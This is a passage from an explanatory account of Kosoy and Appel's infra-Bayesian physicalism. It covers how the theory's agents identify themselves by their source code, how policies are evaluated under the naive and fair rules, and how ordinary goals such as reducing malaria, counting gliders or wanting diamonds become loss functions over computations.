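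The agent in the model consists of a policy and a memory tape, on which it records what it observes and does. The agent and its surroundings evolve together under the ordinary quantum laws, and measurements never collapse the state. In the bridge transform, a physical state is a list of results for every measurement that one could make on the whole system, including the agent. The Born rule, the standard formula for quantum probabilities, gives the probabilities of the results of each measurement on its own. The agent has Knightian uncertainty about how the results of different measurements are correlated, and about its own policy.

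In the smallest example, the agent measures a quantum bit that is equally likely to show 0 or 1, and then takes one of two actions. On the textbook view, the probability that nobody sees a 0 is one half. To find out whether the copy that sees 0 is running, we compare how the world would look if that copy chose the other action, as we did for the lamp. If we only read the memory tape, the two cases look alike whenever the tape shows a 1, so the overlap is one half and we get the textbook answer. But measurements on the agent and the bit together can tell the two cases apart more reliably. The two quantum states have an inner product of ½, and for the best measurement the overlap is

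$$1 - \sqrt{1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2} \approx 0.13.$$

The probability that the copy that sees 0 doesn't run is therefore at most 0.13. The same is true of the copy that sees 1, so both run with probability at least 0.73. When Kosoy spoke to Filan in 2022, the preliminary calculations seemed to show that an agent has only one copy outside very peculiar experiments. The later paper's counterexamples refute this in general, though it may still hold in the limit where the agent has many possible actions.

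Now suppose the agent's loss is 0 if it sees 0 and 1 if it sees 1. The textbook expected loss is 0.5. When an agent has several copies, the paper's loss function counts only the loss of the copy that is best off, which the monotonicity principle permits. The agent then loses 1 only if the copy that sees 0 fails to run, and its worst-case expected loss is about 0.13. The paper describes the agent as more optimistic than the textbook one, because it gives more weight to branches with low losses. This optimism depends a lot on the choice of loss function, and Ogren's revision allows other loss functions.

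It also has little effect on what the agent does. If the agent can get from any situation to any other, the average loss per step under the best policy approaches the textbook value as the number of steps grows. Even if the first measurement is irreversible, the policies that are nearly optimal in the long run are the same on both views. A real disagreement arises with theories in which observation collapses the quantum state. In the physicist Eugene Wigner's thought experiment, a friend makes a measurement in a sealed laboratory, and Wigner then measures the whole laboratory. A friend who wants Wigner to avoid a certain result will choose one policy if she believes that her measurement collapsed the state, and another if she is a physicalist agent.

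In infra-Bayesian physicalism, a branch's amplitude affects only the probability that a copy runs. A copy that does run is as real as any other, just as a copy running on a computer with thin wires is as real as one running on a computer with thick wires. Many-worlds theorists, by contrast, often say that branches with larger amplitudes are in some sense more real.

### The medium

Filan asked Kosoy about two worlds. One runs on quantum mechanics and contains a simulation of a classical universe. The other runs on classical mechanics and contains a computer that simulates the quantum world. Kosoy agreed that a physicalist agent's loss function can't really distinguish them, since the same computations run in both.

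Many people think that the difference matters, at least for minds. Searle compared simulating a mind to simulating a rainstorm, which leaves nobody wet. According to the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, consciousness depends on the physical causes and effects inside a system, so a digital computer could simulate a brain perfectly and have almost no consciousness. On such views, an agent that replaced people with simulations of them would destroy nearly everything of value while its loss stayed at zero.

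The theory can express part of this disagreement. Someone who believes that a mind depends on the chemistry of carbon can define the loss on programs that simulate carbon chemistry in full. A cruder simulation of behaviour won't satisfy that goal, but a silicon computer running the detailed program will. No loss function on (y, α) can express the goal that the carbon itself be real at the bottom level of physics.

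Kosoy replies by asking why the bottom level should matter. If physicists found that the universe consists of strings, or that our world is itself a simulation, it would be strange to care less about trees and happy people. This argument is persuasive against anyone who ties value to a particular theory of physics, but less so against a person who says that her children matter because they are made of the same stuff as she is, whatever that turns out to be. She can accept any such discovery and still care about the difference between her children and a simulation of them on her laptop.

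### Owning an original

Some goals don't seem to be about computations. A collector wants to own a painting by Vermeer, and she would be upset to learn that she had a copy, even one that matched the original atom for atom. Her experience would be the same with either painting, so a loss function defined on her own program with its inputs would have the same value in both cases.

She can do better with a larger program. The original and the copy differ in their histories, since only the original was in Vermeer's studio in Delft. A program that simulates the relevant part of the world over the past four centuries can output where the canvas from the studio ended up. She can then define her loss in terms of whether the universe runs a history in which that canvas hangs on her wall. The same method works for a climber who wants to have been the first to reach a summit, or a son who wants to keep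 a promise to his dead father, because these goals also depend on the course of events.

She can't require that the history take place outside a simulation. If the painting on her wall is a copy, but a computer somewhere runs a complete simulation of a world in which she owns the original, her goal counts as achieved under the loss function. She may well object that she wanted the painting itself, and that a simulated Vermeer is just another copy. She could accept every technical step of Kosoy and Appel's argument and still reject the premise that running the right program amounts to having the thing.

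## The agent's own source code as a special computation

The examples so far covered programs the agent cares about, which simulate a concertgoer, a town or the history of a painting, but left out the agent itself. An agent also needs to know what would happen if it acted differently. A hypothesis that describes the universe from a bird's-eye view doesn't single out the agent, so the agent can't use it to answer this question until something in the hypothesis is identified as the agent. Infra-Bayesian physicalism identifies the agent by its source code, a program called G.

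### The agent among the programs

G takes a history as input and returns an action. Suppose an agent first opens the left or the right door, then sees a red or a green room, and then raises its left or right hand. It may have to act on any of five histories: the empty one at the start, and one for each combination of door and colour. For each history h there is a computation G(h), which is G running on h. Kosoy and Appel (2021), in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, assume that all of these computations are among the programs in R. (If programs output single bits and there are more than two actions, G(h) consists of several programs, one for each bit of the action.)

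Each computational universe y therefore assigns an action Gʸ(h) to each of the five histories h. There are two possible actions for each history, so the agent can behave in 2⁵ = 32 ways, and it treats them all as possible while deciding.

The bridge transform treats G like any other program. On AXRP, Kosoy gave the example of an agent that wants to know whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. The agent compares the world in which it would raise its left hand on seeing red with the world in which it would raise its right. If the two worlds look different, the universe runs G with a red room as input, which is what seeing a red room means for a physicalist agent. Kosoy told a reader of *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* that it doesn't matter where the copy of the agent is, only that the agent sees the room.

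### How a program can refer to its own text

All this requires the agent to know its own code. It may seem impossible for a program to contain a full description of itself, because the description would have to contain a description of the description, and so on forever. Programmers avoid the regress with a trick called quining. A quine, as Chandra, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Gauguin, Descartes, Bayes*, define it, is a deterministic program that prints itself. There are also quines in English:

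> Write the following sentence twice, the second time in quotation marks. "Write the following sentence twice, the second time in quotation marks."

Anyone who follows the instruction writes out exactly these two lines. The text quotes the instruction only once, but the reader uses that quotation twice, first to reproduce the instruction and then to reproduce the quotation itself.

A program that has rebuilt its text in this way can store the text and calculate with it instead of printing it. An agent can therefore begin by reconstructing G and then work out what an agent with the code G should do. The text doesn't include the contents of the computer's memory at a given moment, but the theory doesn't need them, because the history that G receives as input takes the place of memory.

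### Supposing that the agent follows a policy

To evaluate a policy π, the agent supposes that G outputs the actions π prescribes. It does this by discarding every contribution in its belief that gives weight to any other output.

This works only if the agent has Knightian uncertainty about its own actions. Suppose an agent can cross a river by a bridge, at a loss of 1, or by swimming, at a loss of 10. If its belief is a single distribution that gives the bridge a probability of 0.99, then supposing that it swims leaves a weight of only 0.01. The missing weight adds nothing to the loss, so the expected loss is 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 for swimming and 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 for the bridge. The agent swims because it was almost sure that it wouldn't. Under complete Knightian uncertainty, the belief includes a contribution with all its weight on the bridge and another with all its weight on swimming. The losses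 are then 1 and 10, so the agent takes the bridge.

It remains to define which pairs (y, α) are consistent with following π. The naive rule requires G to agree with π on every history:

$$C^\pi_{\text{naive}} = \{(y,\alpha) : y \in \alpha \text{ and } G^y(h) = \pi(h) \text{ for every history } h\}$$

This is the approach of updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses the best policy for all situations in advance. Kosoy and Appel reject it because it makes the agent responsible for copies of itself that somebody has started with fake memories.

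For example, suppose an agent gives equal probability to two hypotheses. Under the first, it is in a laboratory with two buttons, looks at a label and reads, correctly, that button A is safe. Pressing A leads to a loss of 0 and pressing B to a loss of 1. Under the second, nobody has ever run the agent's first step, and somebody starts G with a made-up memory of having looked at the label and read that A is safe. If the output is "press A", this person destroys something the agent values, which leads to a loss of 5.

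| Rule | Action after reading "A is safe" | Loss in the laboratory | Loss in the simulation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Press A | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Naive | Press B | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Fair | Press A | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Fair | Press B | 1 | 5 | 3 |

Under the naive rule, the agent presses B even if it is in the laboratory and has just read that A is safe. A better label wouldn't help, since a simulator can fake the memory of reading any label. The agent can't learn under this rule because it can't trust its memory.

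### The fair rule

The fair rule requires G to agree with π only on genuine histories:

$$C^\pi_{\text{fair}} = \{(y,\alpha) : y \in \alpha \text{ and } G^y(h) = \pi(h) \text{ for every } h \in H_{y\alpha}\}$$

The set of genuine histories, H_{yα}, contains a history h if it meets two conditions:

1. At every earlier step of h, G outputs the action that h records, in every computational universe in α.
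2. The answers that the agent's computer gives in h are consistent with y.

The first condition means that the universe ran G at each earlier step and that the remembered action is the one G chose. The second matters because the agent can learn the outputs of programs by running them on a computer. If h records that the computer gave 64 as the answer to 7 × 9, h isn't genuine in any computational universe where the answer is 63.

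In the simulation with the buttons, nobody ran the agent's first step, so the memory of the label isn't genuine and the policy doesn't determine what G outputs there. The agent has Knightian uncertainty about that output, so it assumes the worst case, a loss of 5, for every policy. Its choice therefore depends only on the laboratory, and it presses A. If it is actually in the simulation, it still presses A and loses 5, whereas an agent using the naive rule would have lost nothing. Kosoy accepts this drawback and treats what such a simulation does as external to the agent and outside its control.

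Filan asked whether going to sleep or having a general anaesthetic would make a history discontinuous. It wouldn't, because nothing enters the sequence of actions and observations while the agent is unconscious. The rule also allows some simulations. If somebody runs G through a whole simulated life from the first step, each step is realized and the history is genuine. This fits the theory's computationalism, which holds that the agent has lived that life.

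The first condition concerns only earlier steps, so a history can be genuine even if its last observation never occurs. The man who wants to be the sort of person who would refuse a bribe can therefore achieve his goal even if nobody ever offers him one, provided he lived through everything up to the moment when the offer could have come. His policy then determines his response, and he achieves the goal by adopting a policy of refusing. But if the offer could have come only after a career as a customs officer, which he chose not to begin, his policy doesn't determine his response, and he has to assume the worst about it. The naive rule would have let him achieve the goal in both cases.

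### The loss of a policy

With the fair rule in place, Kosoy and Appel define the loss of a policy as

$$L_{\text{pol}}(\pi) = \left(\Lambda \cap \top_{C^\pi_{\text{fair}}}\right)(L)$$

Λ is the agent's belief about pairs (y, α), averaged over its hypotheses. C^π_fair is the set of pairs in which the agent follows π on every genuine history, and ⊤ with this set as its subscript is the set of all contributions that give weight only to those pairs. The intersection ∩ keeps the contributions that also belong to Λ. Applying the result to the loss function L gives the largest expected loss among them. The loss of π is therefore the worst expected loss that the agent considers possible if it follows π. The averages under the fair rule in the table are two values of L_pol.

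The agent chooses the policy with the smallest L_pol. It makes this choice once, before seeing anything, and never updates its beliefs in the usual sense. Observations affect what it does because a policy can prescribe different actions for different histories.

Kosoy and Appel describe the fair rule as tentative because they had only one result in its favour when they introduced it. The result is that C^π_fair doesn't depend on what π prescribes for histories that π makes impossible. If the agent's policy is to open the left door, a history in which it remembers opening the right door can't be genuine, because G didn't choose that action. Policies that open the left door and differ only in what they prescribe after the right door therefore count as the same. The same applies with the doors swapped, so the 32 policies reduce to eight (two choices of door × two responses to red × two responses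 to green).

If there is a boundary between agent and environment, and the agent can't use its computer to simulate itself on histories that didn't happen, then for a physicalist agent that cares only about its own histories, each policy has the same loss as it does in the standard model.

Neither result shows that the agent can learn, although learning was the reason for preferring the fair rule. Kosoy described to Filan what a simple guarantee might be. If some experiment reveals which universe the agent is in, and the agent loses almost nothing by performing it, then the agent should do about as well as if it had known from the start. Looking at the label is such an experiment. Kosoy and Appel had not proved such a bound, and in 2025 *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* still called the missing connection to learning theory the biggest gap in the theory. Kosoy has also sketched a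 more elaborate rule for an agent that trains on a simulator before it acts, so the definition may well change.

### "My happiness" and "Alice's happiness"

Kosoy and Appel also let the loss function L depend on the agent's code G, as well as on y and α. This covers the earlier example of Alice and an AI that each want to be happy. If W(P, y, α) is the loss when the program P isn't happy, the goal "my own happiness" is W(G, y, α), and the goal "Alice's happiness" is W(Alice, y, α) whatever the agent's code is.

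The difference matters if engineers replace an agent with a different program that has the same goal. If the goal was for Alice to be happy, the new program still works for Alice's happiness. If the goal was for the agent itself to be happy, the new program works for its own happiness instead of the old agent's.

Goals that refer to G have an odd consequence when several machines run the same code. Suppose two robots share one charging station, and each has a loss of 0 if its source code G ever runs with an input showing a full battery, and 1 otherwise. If the robots run different programs, they compete for the station. But if they run the same program, charging either robot brings the loss of both to 0, because the universe then runs G with the right input. Neither robot cares which of them is charged, because the theory doesn't count how many copies of a computation run. Most people would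 not be so indifferent between themselves and an identical twin.

### How far the privilege goes

According to *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, a physicalist agent does not regard itself as inherently special. This is true of its hypotheses, in which its body is one more part of the universe and the agent needn't exist at all. If nothing in a universe depends on G, every policy has the same loss there, so the agent can more or less ignore that hypothesis.

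This also lets the agent take its own existence into account, which a Cartesian agent can't do. Suppose the agent finds two theories of its origin equally probable, but its code has an 80% chance of running under the first and a 10% chance under the second. If a choice matters equally under both theories whenever the code runs, it affects the expected loss about eight times as much through the first theory as through the second, so the agent acts much as if its existence were evidence for the first.

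A hypothesis that gives the agent a special role in physics needs extra bits to describe that role. In the towel example, a Cartesian agent needs only ten extra bits to express the belief that physics changes when its camera goes black. A physicalist hypothesis to the same effect has to specify whose camera it is, which Kosoy and Appel estimate adds about the length of the agent's source code, G. If G is a million bits long, this reduces the hypothesis's weight by a factor of about 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, compared with about a thousand for the Cartesian hypothesis.

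The decision rule uses the same million bits without a complexity penalty, because quining supplies them. Kosoy and Appel acknowledge this privilege. They point out that one could describe a physicalist agent that cares only about its own histories as a Cartesian agent with a peculiar prior, but writing down that prior would require G. A highly intelligent Cartesian agent with the ordinary Solomonoff prior would start out thinking physicalism very improbable and would need a lot of data to change its mind. The same holds for an intelligent physicalist agent considering a Cartesian boundary. So which of the two is simpler depends on whether a hypothesis may refer to G without spelling it out. Kosoy and Appel suggest that a prior that measures complexity relative to the agent's own code might make the two roughly equivalent.

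A decision theory probably has to give the agent's source code some special status of this kind, because it has to specify what the agent is choosing. Infra-Bayesian physicalism assumes that the agent knows which program it is, but the agent has to find out whether the universe runs that program, and where.

### Programs that are equivalent to G

Many programs behave exactly as G does, such as G with an added comment that the computer ignores. But each is a different element of R, and the decision rule refers only to G.

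Suppose two robots play a prisoner's dilemma, in which each loses 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, it loses nothing and the other loses 3. If both run G on the same history, there is only one computation, and the agent's choice determines what both robots do. The agent loses 1 by cooperating and 2 by defecting, so it cooperates. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* classifies this as functional decision theory, in which an agent chooses the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs. Causal decision theory, which considers only an action's causal effects, would recommend defecting. It would also make the formalism more complicated by requiring definitions of time and causation.

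The other robot might instead run a rewritten version, G′. If the agent's beliefs exclude every computational universe in which G and G′ differ, it still cooperates. But if it has no idea how the two are related, it assumes the worst. It could then lose 3 by cooperating and 2 by defecting, so it defects. The theory therefore doesn't need to specify which of the equivalent programs is the agent, as long as the agent knows that they are equivalent. This is easy to see when the programs differ only in a comment. In general, no algorithm can tell whether two arbitrary programs always give the same output, so an agent will sometimes treat equivalent programs as unrelated to its own.

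The theory's advice is similarly ambiguous. Many different programs can implement "Reconstruct your own code and minimize L_pol", each substituting its own code for G, and they may not all choose the same action. Kosoy has suggested that this could be an advantage, since one version might do as well as causal decision theory in some puzzles where another does worse.

### Agents whose code changes

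*Embedded Agency* (2019) surveys the obstacles to a theory of agents that are part of their world. It emphasises that such agents consist of parts that can be modified and can work against each other. Infra-Bayesian physicalism represents the agent by a fixed program, so it has to treat some changes as the end of the agent. Kosoy told Filan that one can view being modified as a special case of being destroyed.

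The agent's program G receives the whole history as input, so it can behave very differently after a year of experience and still be the same program. It can even rewrite its own files, provided that the new code still computes the action that the original would have given for that history. After a patch from outside, however, the universe may stop running G on new histories. An agent that wants Alice to be happy can judge the patched program by what it does for Alice, as it would judge any other machine, but one that wants its own happiness has no reason to care about the patched program's happiness, even if the patch changed one line and left every memory in place. People who expect to survive a small change to their brains would probably not accept this account of what they want for themselves.

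Somebody may also tamper with the agent's memory without changing its code. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* says that formal guarantees require assumptions such as an uncorrupted memory. If a technician alters the record of a step on which the agent has already acted, the agent's later histories will normally not be genuine, because they include a step at which G never ran. The agent then does whatever would be best if its memories were true, because only the hypotheses under which they are true affect its choice.

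### Agents that don't know their code

Humans can't quine, because nobody knows the program their brain runs, if it runs one. It is therefore unclear how a person could use the theory or how the theory could describe a person. Kosoy and Appel first listed uncertainty about the agent's own source code as something the theory should be extended to allow, but later noted that such an extension might be unnecessary.

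Kosoy's reason is that the theory can serve as advice or as a description. As advice, it recommends a procedure that finds its own code by quining. A person who follows this procedure is in effect running a physicalist agent in their head that has the person's own beliefs and goals. As a description, the theory needs only an observer who knows the agent's code and can measure how well that code pursues a goal.

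The second answer seems right, though nobody yet has the code of a human brain. The first works for a person who wants malaria to end. It works less well if she wants to be happy herself, because G is then the code of the procedure, but she wants the program that is her to be happy. To state that goal as a loss function, she would have to specify her own program, which she doesn't know. She might be able to learn something about it from evidence. Chandra and colleagues describe a "gauguine", a probabilistic program that infers its own source code by repeatedly guessing it, but a human brain would be a far harder case.

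## Turning ordinary goals into losses over computations

Few people could state a goal as a function of the pair (y, α). A designer is more likely to assign a number to each way an agent's life could go, and a doctor wants fewer people to have malaria. Kosoy and Appel give a recipe for turning such goals into loss functions on these pairs. They apply it to an agent's own experiences, hidden states of the world, cellular automata (grids of cells that change by a fixed rule) and, less formally, diamonds and people.

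The recipe starts from an ordinary loss L, which assigns a number to every complete history, from the first moment to the last. A universe may compute only part of such a history, or parts of several that disagree. Kosoy and Appel therefore define the "physicalized" loss in three steps:

1. Find every partial history that the universe computes.
2. For each one, take the largest loss among the complete histories that continue it.
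3. Take the smallest of these numbers.

If the universe doesn't compute how a history continues, the maximum in step 2 makes the agent assume the worst continuation. The minimum in step 3 applies when the universe computes several histories, and it selects the one with the lowest loss.

The result always obeys the monotonicity principle, because realizing more computations can only add partial histories to the list, and the minimum over a longer list is never larger. An average would not obey it. If a universe computes one history with a loss of 3, also computing a history with a loss of 4 would raise the average from 3 to 3.5. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* lifts this restriction and so permits many other losses for agents with several copies.

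### An agent that cares about its own experiences

Kosoy's example of a selfish goal, in conversation with Filan, is that the universe should run the agent's source code on an input that describes a nice bath and some tasty food. In its ordinary form, such a goal is a loss on the agent's complete lives. The agent that opens a door, sees a coloured room and raises a hand has eight of these. Suppose its losses are as follows:

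| Door | Room | Loss if it raises its left hand | Loss if it raises its right hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Red | 4 | 7 |
| Left | Green | 1 | 3 |
| Right | Red | 5 | 9 |
| Right | Green | 2 | 6 |

A partial life consists of a history h and the action a that follows it, written ha. The agent has experienced ha if h is genuine, in the sense of the fair rule, and the universe also runs G on h, with output a:

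$$X_{y\alpha} = \{\,ha : h \in H_{y\alpha} \text{ and } G^{y'}(h) = a \text{ for every } y' \in \alpha\,\}$$

The last step makes the difference between a genuine history and an experienced one. If the agent dies as it opens the left door, the history "left door, red room" is still genuine, but the agent never experiences it, because nothing runs G on the red room. With d standing for a complete life, the physicalized loss is

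$$L_{\text{phys}}(y,\alpha) = \min_{ha \in X_{y\alpha}} \ \max_{d \text{ continues } ha} L(d).$$

Suppose that the only programs are G running on each of the five histories. A computational universe is then one of the 32 possible policies, and α is a set of policies. Let y be the policy of opening the left door, raising the left hand on seeing red and raising the right hand on seeing green. Here are three universes in which the agent follows it:

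| | Policies in α | Experienced partial lives, with the worst loss that could follow | L_phys |
|---|---|---|---|
| One full life, in a red room | 8 | left door (7); left door, red, left hand (4) | 4 |
| A life that ends at the door | 16 | left door (7) | 7 |
| Two copies, one in each room | 4 | left door (7); left door, red, left hand (4); left door, green, right hand (3) | 3 |

In the first universe, the agent's loss is exactly the loss of the life it led. The entry for the door alone doesn't change this, because extending a partial life can only rule out continuations, so the worst one left can't be worse than before.

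The agent whose life ends at the door gets a loss of 7, the loss for the life in which it sees red and raises its right hand, even though it would never have done that under its policy. The maximum covers everything that could have followed the first step, including actions that G would not have chosen, so the loss of a shortened life doesn't depend on what the agent would have gone on to do.

The two copies in the third universe open the same door, because the same program gives the same output on the same input. They can differ only in what they see and in how they respond to it. The loss is 3, that of the copy in the green room, and it would still be 3 if the copy in the red room raised its right hand and lost 7. Whether death should be this bad and extra copies this harmless depends on the monotonicity principle.

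The formula doesn't cover a universe that never runs G, because such a universe has no experienced lives to take the minimum over. The natural choice is to assign such a universe the largest loss in the table, 9, which keeps the loss monotone and gives every policy the same result.

Kosoy and Appel call this definition "somewhat arbitrary". They like that any earlier part of an experienced life is itself experienced, that the loss is monotone, and that an agent with one full life gets that life's ordinary loss. Other definitions share these features. One could give every shortened life a loss of 9, regardless of what happened before it was cut short. One could also subtract 0.1 for each full life beyond the first, giving the two copies above a loss of 2.9. Either rule would leave the 4 in the first row unchanged. The ordinary loss function doesn't cover shortened or multiple lives, so its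 designer has to decide how to value them.

### When the translation changes nothing

An agent that really is separate from its environment should not behave differently because somebody has restated its goal. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel prove that it doesn't. Let W be an agent's belief about its environment in the standard model, extended to allow Knightian uncertainty. For each policy π, W gives an ultracontribution over complete lives, and W(π; L) is the worst expected loss if the agent follows π. To turn W into a physicalist hypothesis Θ_W, we take the complete lives as the physical states, take G on each history as the only programs, and give the agent complete Knightian uncertainty about its own policy. Corollary 4.3 then states that, for every policy,

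$$\left(\mathrm{pr}\,\mathrm{Br}(\Theta_W) \cap \top_{C^\pi_{\text{fair}}}\right)(L_{\text{phys}}) = W(\pi; L).$$

The left side is the loss of π in infra-Bayesian physicalism, and the right side is its loss in the standard model. The corollary requires W to be causal, meaning that it is built from environments in which each observation depends only on what the agent has actually done and seen so far. If the agent has a computer, W must also predict only answers consistent with the agent's policy.

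The proof works out which facts each life reveals. Suppose the life is "left door, red, left hand". Eight of the 32 policies could have produced it, and the bridge transform makes α the set of those eight. All eight open the left door and, on seeing red, raise the left hand and not the right, so the agent has experienced both steps of this life. The eight differ in what they do in a green room, so the agent has not experienced a green room. The experienced partial lives are therefore exactly this life and its beginnings, and the minimum is the life's ordinary loss, 4.

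For example, suppose the room behind the left door is red with probability 0.25 and green with probability 0.75. Under the policy above, the expected loss is 0.25 × 4 + 0.75 × 3 = 3.25 on both sides of the equation. The loss in the table for two copies was lower, at 3, because that universe contained both rooms, whereas here the agent will see only one room and is uncertain which.

Corollary 4.5 extends the result to an agent that can run other programs on its computer. W doesn't determine how much of the rest of mathematics the physical world computes, so the proof compares two extremes: the world fixes the output of every other program, or it fixes none of them. A selfish loss depends only on the runs of G, so it is the same at both extremes and everywhere in between. This holds only if the outputs of the other programs don't restrict which policies the agent could follow. An agent that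 uses its computer to simulate itself violates this condition, and should expect to experience what it simulates.

The equality also fails if somebody else simulates the agent in a situation that never occurs. Suppose a predictor works out which hand the agent would raise if the room behind the left door were green, then paints that room red if it would be the right hand and green otherwise. The agent with the policy above opens the left door, finds a red room and raises its left hand. Its ordinary loss is 4. But the red paint also reveals what G does on seeing green, so all the policies in α agree on that as well. The agent therefore counts as having experienced a green room in which it raised its right hand, and its physicalized loss is 3. It would still be 3 if the agent raised the wrong hand in the real, red room.

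Kosoy and Appel regard this as an artifact and suggest two ways around it. One is to use a loss that isn't selfish and counts only copies in what they call "baseline reality". The other relies on judging a shortened life by its worst continuation. A predictor will probably switch the simulation off once it has the answer. If the agent's life normally has many more steps, this cuts the simulated copy's life short, and its worst continuation is unlikely to be better than the real life. The second approach doesn't help in the example, because raising a hand is the agent's last action and the simulated life is complete.

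The quantum agent whose loss was 0.13 instead of the textbook 0.5 is another exception. If the physical state recorded only the agent's memory tape, the reasoning behind Corollary 4.3 would apply and give 0.5. But measurements on the agent and its surroundings together can reveal more about what G does, and a more detailed physical state can lower the loss but never raise it. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* uses this to prove that the physicalized loss is at most the textbook loss for any policy.

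### Hidden states

A selfish loss can't express the goal of reducing malaria in villages that no clinic serves. For goals like this, Kosoy and Appel introduce a set S of hidden states and two rules. The observation rule E gives what the agent observes in each state. The transition rule T takes a state, an action by the agent and a move by nature, and returns the next state. Nature's moves represent whatever T doesn't specify, such as the weather. A complete history lists all the actions, moves, observations and states, and the loss L can depend on any of them.

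T is a program, so the universe may or may not run it on a given input. A partial history is admissible if it meets three conditions:

- The agent has experienced the visible part, which consists of the actions and observations.
- Each observation is the one that E gives for the state at that time.
- In every computational universe in α, T leads from each state to the next.

The physicalized loss is again the worst loss that could follow an admissible history, minimized over all the admissible histories.

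Suppose a district has 5,000 people, and L is the number who are sick at the end. The agent asks for the figures and reads that the clinics have 100 cases. It sends nurses to the villages, reads that the clinics again have 100 cases, and closes the file. Its experience fits all three of these histories:

| Cases at the first report | Weather | Cases at the second report | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
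| 100 in clinics, 900 elsewhere | dry | 100 in clinics, 200 elsewhere | 300 |
| 100 in clinics, 900 elsewhere | wet | 100 in clinics, 500 elsewhere | 600 |
| 100 in clinics, 0 elsewhere | dry | 100 in clinics, 0 elsewhere | 100 |

The histories differ in the input T runs on. If the universe runs T only on the input in the first row, only the first history is admissible to the end, and the loss is 300. The others are admissible up to the first report, but the universe doesn't compute what comes next. In their worst continuation, all 5,000 people are sick, so these histories don't affect the minimum.

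Forged reports therefore don't satisfy this agent. If somebody sends it the same figures in a universe with no district, and nothing there runs T, its loss is 5,000. But because the definition takes the minimum, a simulation can lower the loss. Suppose the first row describes the real district, and an epidemiologist runs T on a computer with the healthier district in the third row as input. The third history is now admissible too, since it fits the agent's reports equally well, and the loss drops from 300 to 100 although nobody has recovered. The definition treats the simulated district as being as real as the actual one, then counts only the healthier of the two. A more detailed T would make such a run take more computation but wouldn't rule it out.

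T is part of the goal's definition, not a claim about how the physical world works. It defines what "a district with 900 unreported cases" means for the agent, and each hypothesis about physics then implies something about whether T runs and on which inputs.

Kosoy and Appel also describe a version in which T does not take the agent's action as an input. The agent's hardware is then part of the state. The agent can still affect what happens, because its beliefs connect the output of G with the behaviour of T. If the agent supposes that G outputs the decision to send the nurses, it expects the universe to run T on states in which the nurses are in the villages.

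### Gliders in the Game of Life

An agent can also care about a world it has no contact with. Conway's Game of Life is a cellular automaton on an infinite grid of square cells, each alive or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. All other cells are dead at the next step. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that reappears every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. Suppose an agent wants as many gliders as possible.

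A cell's state depends on its own state and its neighbours' states one step earlier, which together form a 3 × 3 square. Two steps earlier it depends on a 5 × 5 square, and t steps earlier on a (2t + 1) × (2t + 1) square. The earlier cells that could have influenced a cell form its past light cone, a term from physics for the region of space and time from which light could have reached an event.

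Let T_t be the program that takes a square of (2t + 1)² cells and returns the state of the middle cell t steps later. In place of a partial life, the agent considers a finite region C of the grid's space and time, with a state for every cell in it. The region is admissible if it meets two conditions:

1. For every cell in C, the whole past light cone of that cell is also in C.
2. For every cell in C and every earlier step, the cell's state is the one that T_t gives for the earlier square, in every computational universe in α.

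The agent then assumes the worst about the rest of the grid and takes the best admissible region:

$$L_{\text{c-phys}}(y,\alpha) = \min_{(C,h)} \ \max_{g \text{ agrees with } h \text{ on } C} L(g)$$

Here h gives the states of the cells in C, and g is a complete history of the infinite grid.

For example, let L be ten minus the number of gliders at step 4, or zero if there are more than ten. A glider with a border of dead cells fits in a patch of 5 × 5 cells. The past light cones of those 25 cells cover 7 × 7 cells at step 3, 9 × 9 at step 2, 11 × 11 at step 1 and 13 × 13 at the start, so C contains 25 + 49 + 81 + 121 + 169 = 445 cells. Suppose a computer starts from a 13 × 13 square that contains one glider and nothing else, and calculates the patch at step 4. The region is then admissible. In the worst case there are no other gliders, which gives a loss of 9. Nothing outside the region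 can destroy the glider inside it, because C contains everything that could have influenced the patch.

The loss must not count gliders at step 0, so the example counts them at step 4. A region of only step-0 cells meets both conditions automatically, because there are no earlier cells to check. The agent would therefore be credited with any number of starting gliders even if nothing ran.

The second condition also needs to cover every T_t, not just T₁. The input to T₁ is a square of nine cells, so there are only 2⁹ = 512 possible inputs, and a computer that had run T₁ on all of them would have realized every one-step change that can occur in the Game of Life. If the definition checked only single steps, every possible history of the grid would be admissible. Requiring T₂, T₃ and so on prevents this only if the agent doesn't start out certain that T₂ is T₁ applied twice. An agent with that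 certainty rules out every computational universe where the two disagree, so for it the 512 calculations already determine the outputs of T₂, and the same goes for T₃ and so on. This is a practical reason for the theory to need a prior that starts out ignorant about programs.

As Kosoy and Appel state it, the definition still miscounts gliders. C doesn't have to be a single connected region, and T_t takes a pattern as input but not the pattern's position on the grid. So once a computer has calculated the patch with one glider, we can let C consist of ten copies of those 445 cells, far apart on the grid. Every copy passes the test because the computations are the same. The loss falls from 9 to 0, although the computer has calculated only one glider.

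A small fix would be to require C to be the past light cone of a single cell. Ten gliders would then count only if the universe ran T_t on one large square whose history contained all ten.

### Diamonds

To define a loss for an agent that wants diamonds, Kosoy and Appel replace the Game of Life with a theory of physics. The agent's designers choose a theory in which "diamond" has a definition. This could be classical physics, where a diamond is a stone with a certain hardness, density and so on, or non-relativistic quantum mechanics, where it is a certain arrangement of carbon atoms. A program simulates the theory, and a possible history counts as real if the universe realizes that simulation from the corresponding starting conditions. As with gliders, the agent's loss is the loss of the worst outcome that could follow the best real history.

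The two definitions might pick out the same stones in our universe but different ones in another. Kosoy and Appel compare this with Twin Earth, Hilary Putnam's imaginary planet where a liquid looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical composition. If a universe contained hard, clear stones that were not made of carbon, an agent with the classical definition might want more of them, while an agent with the molecular definition would not care. Kosoy and Appel think neither definition is right or wrong, so the designers must decide what they mean.

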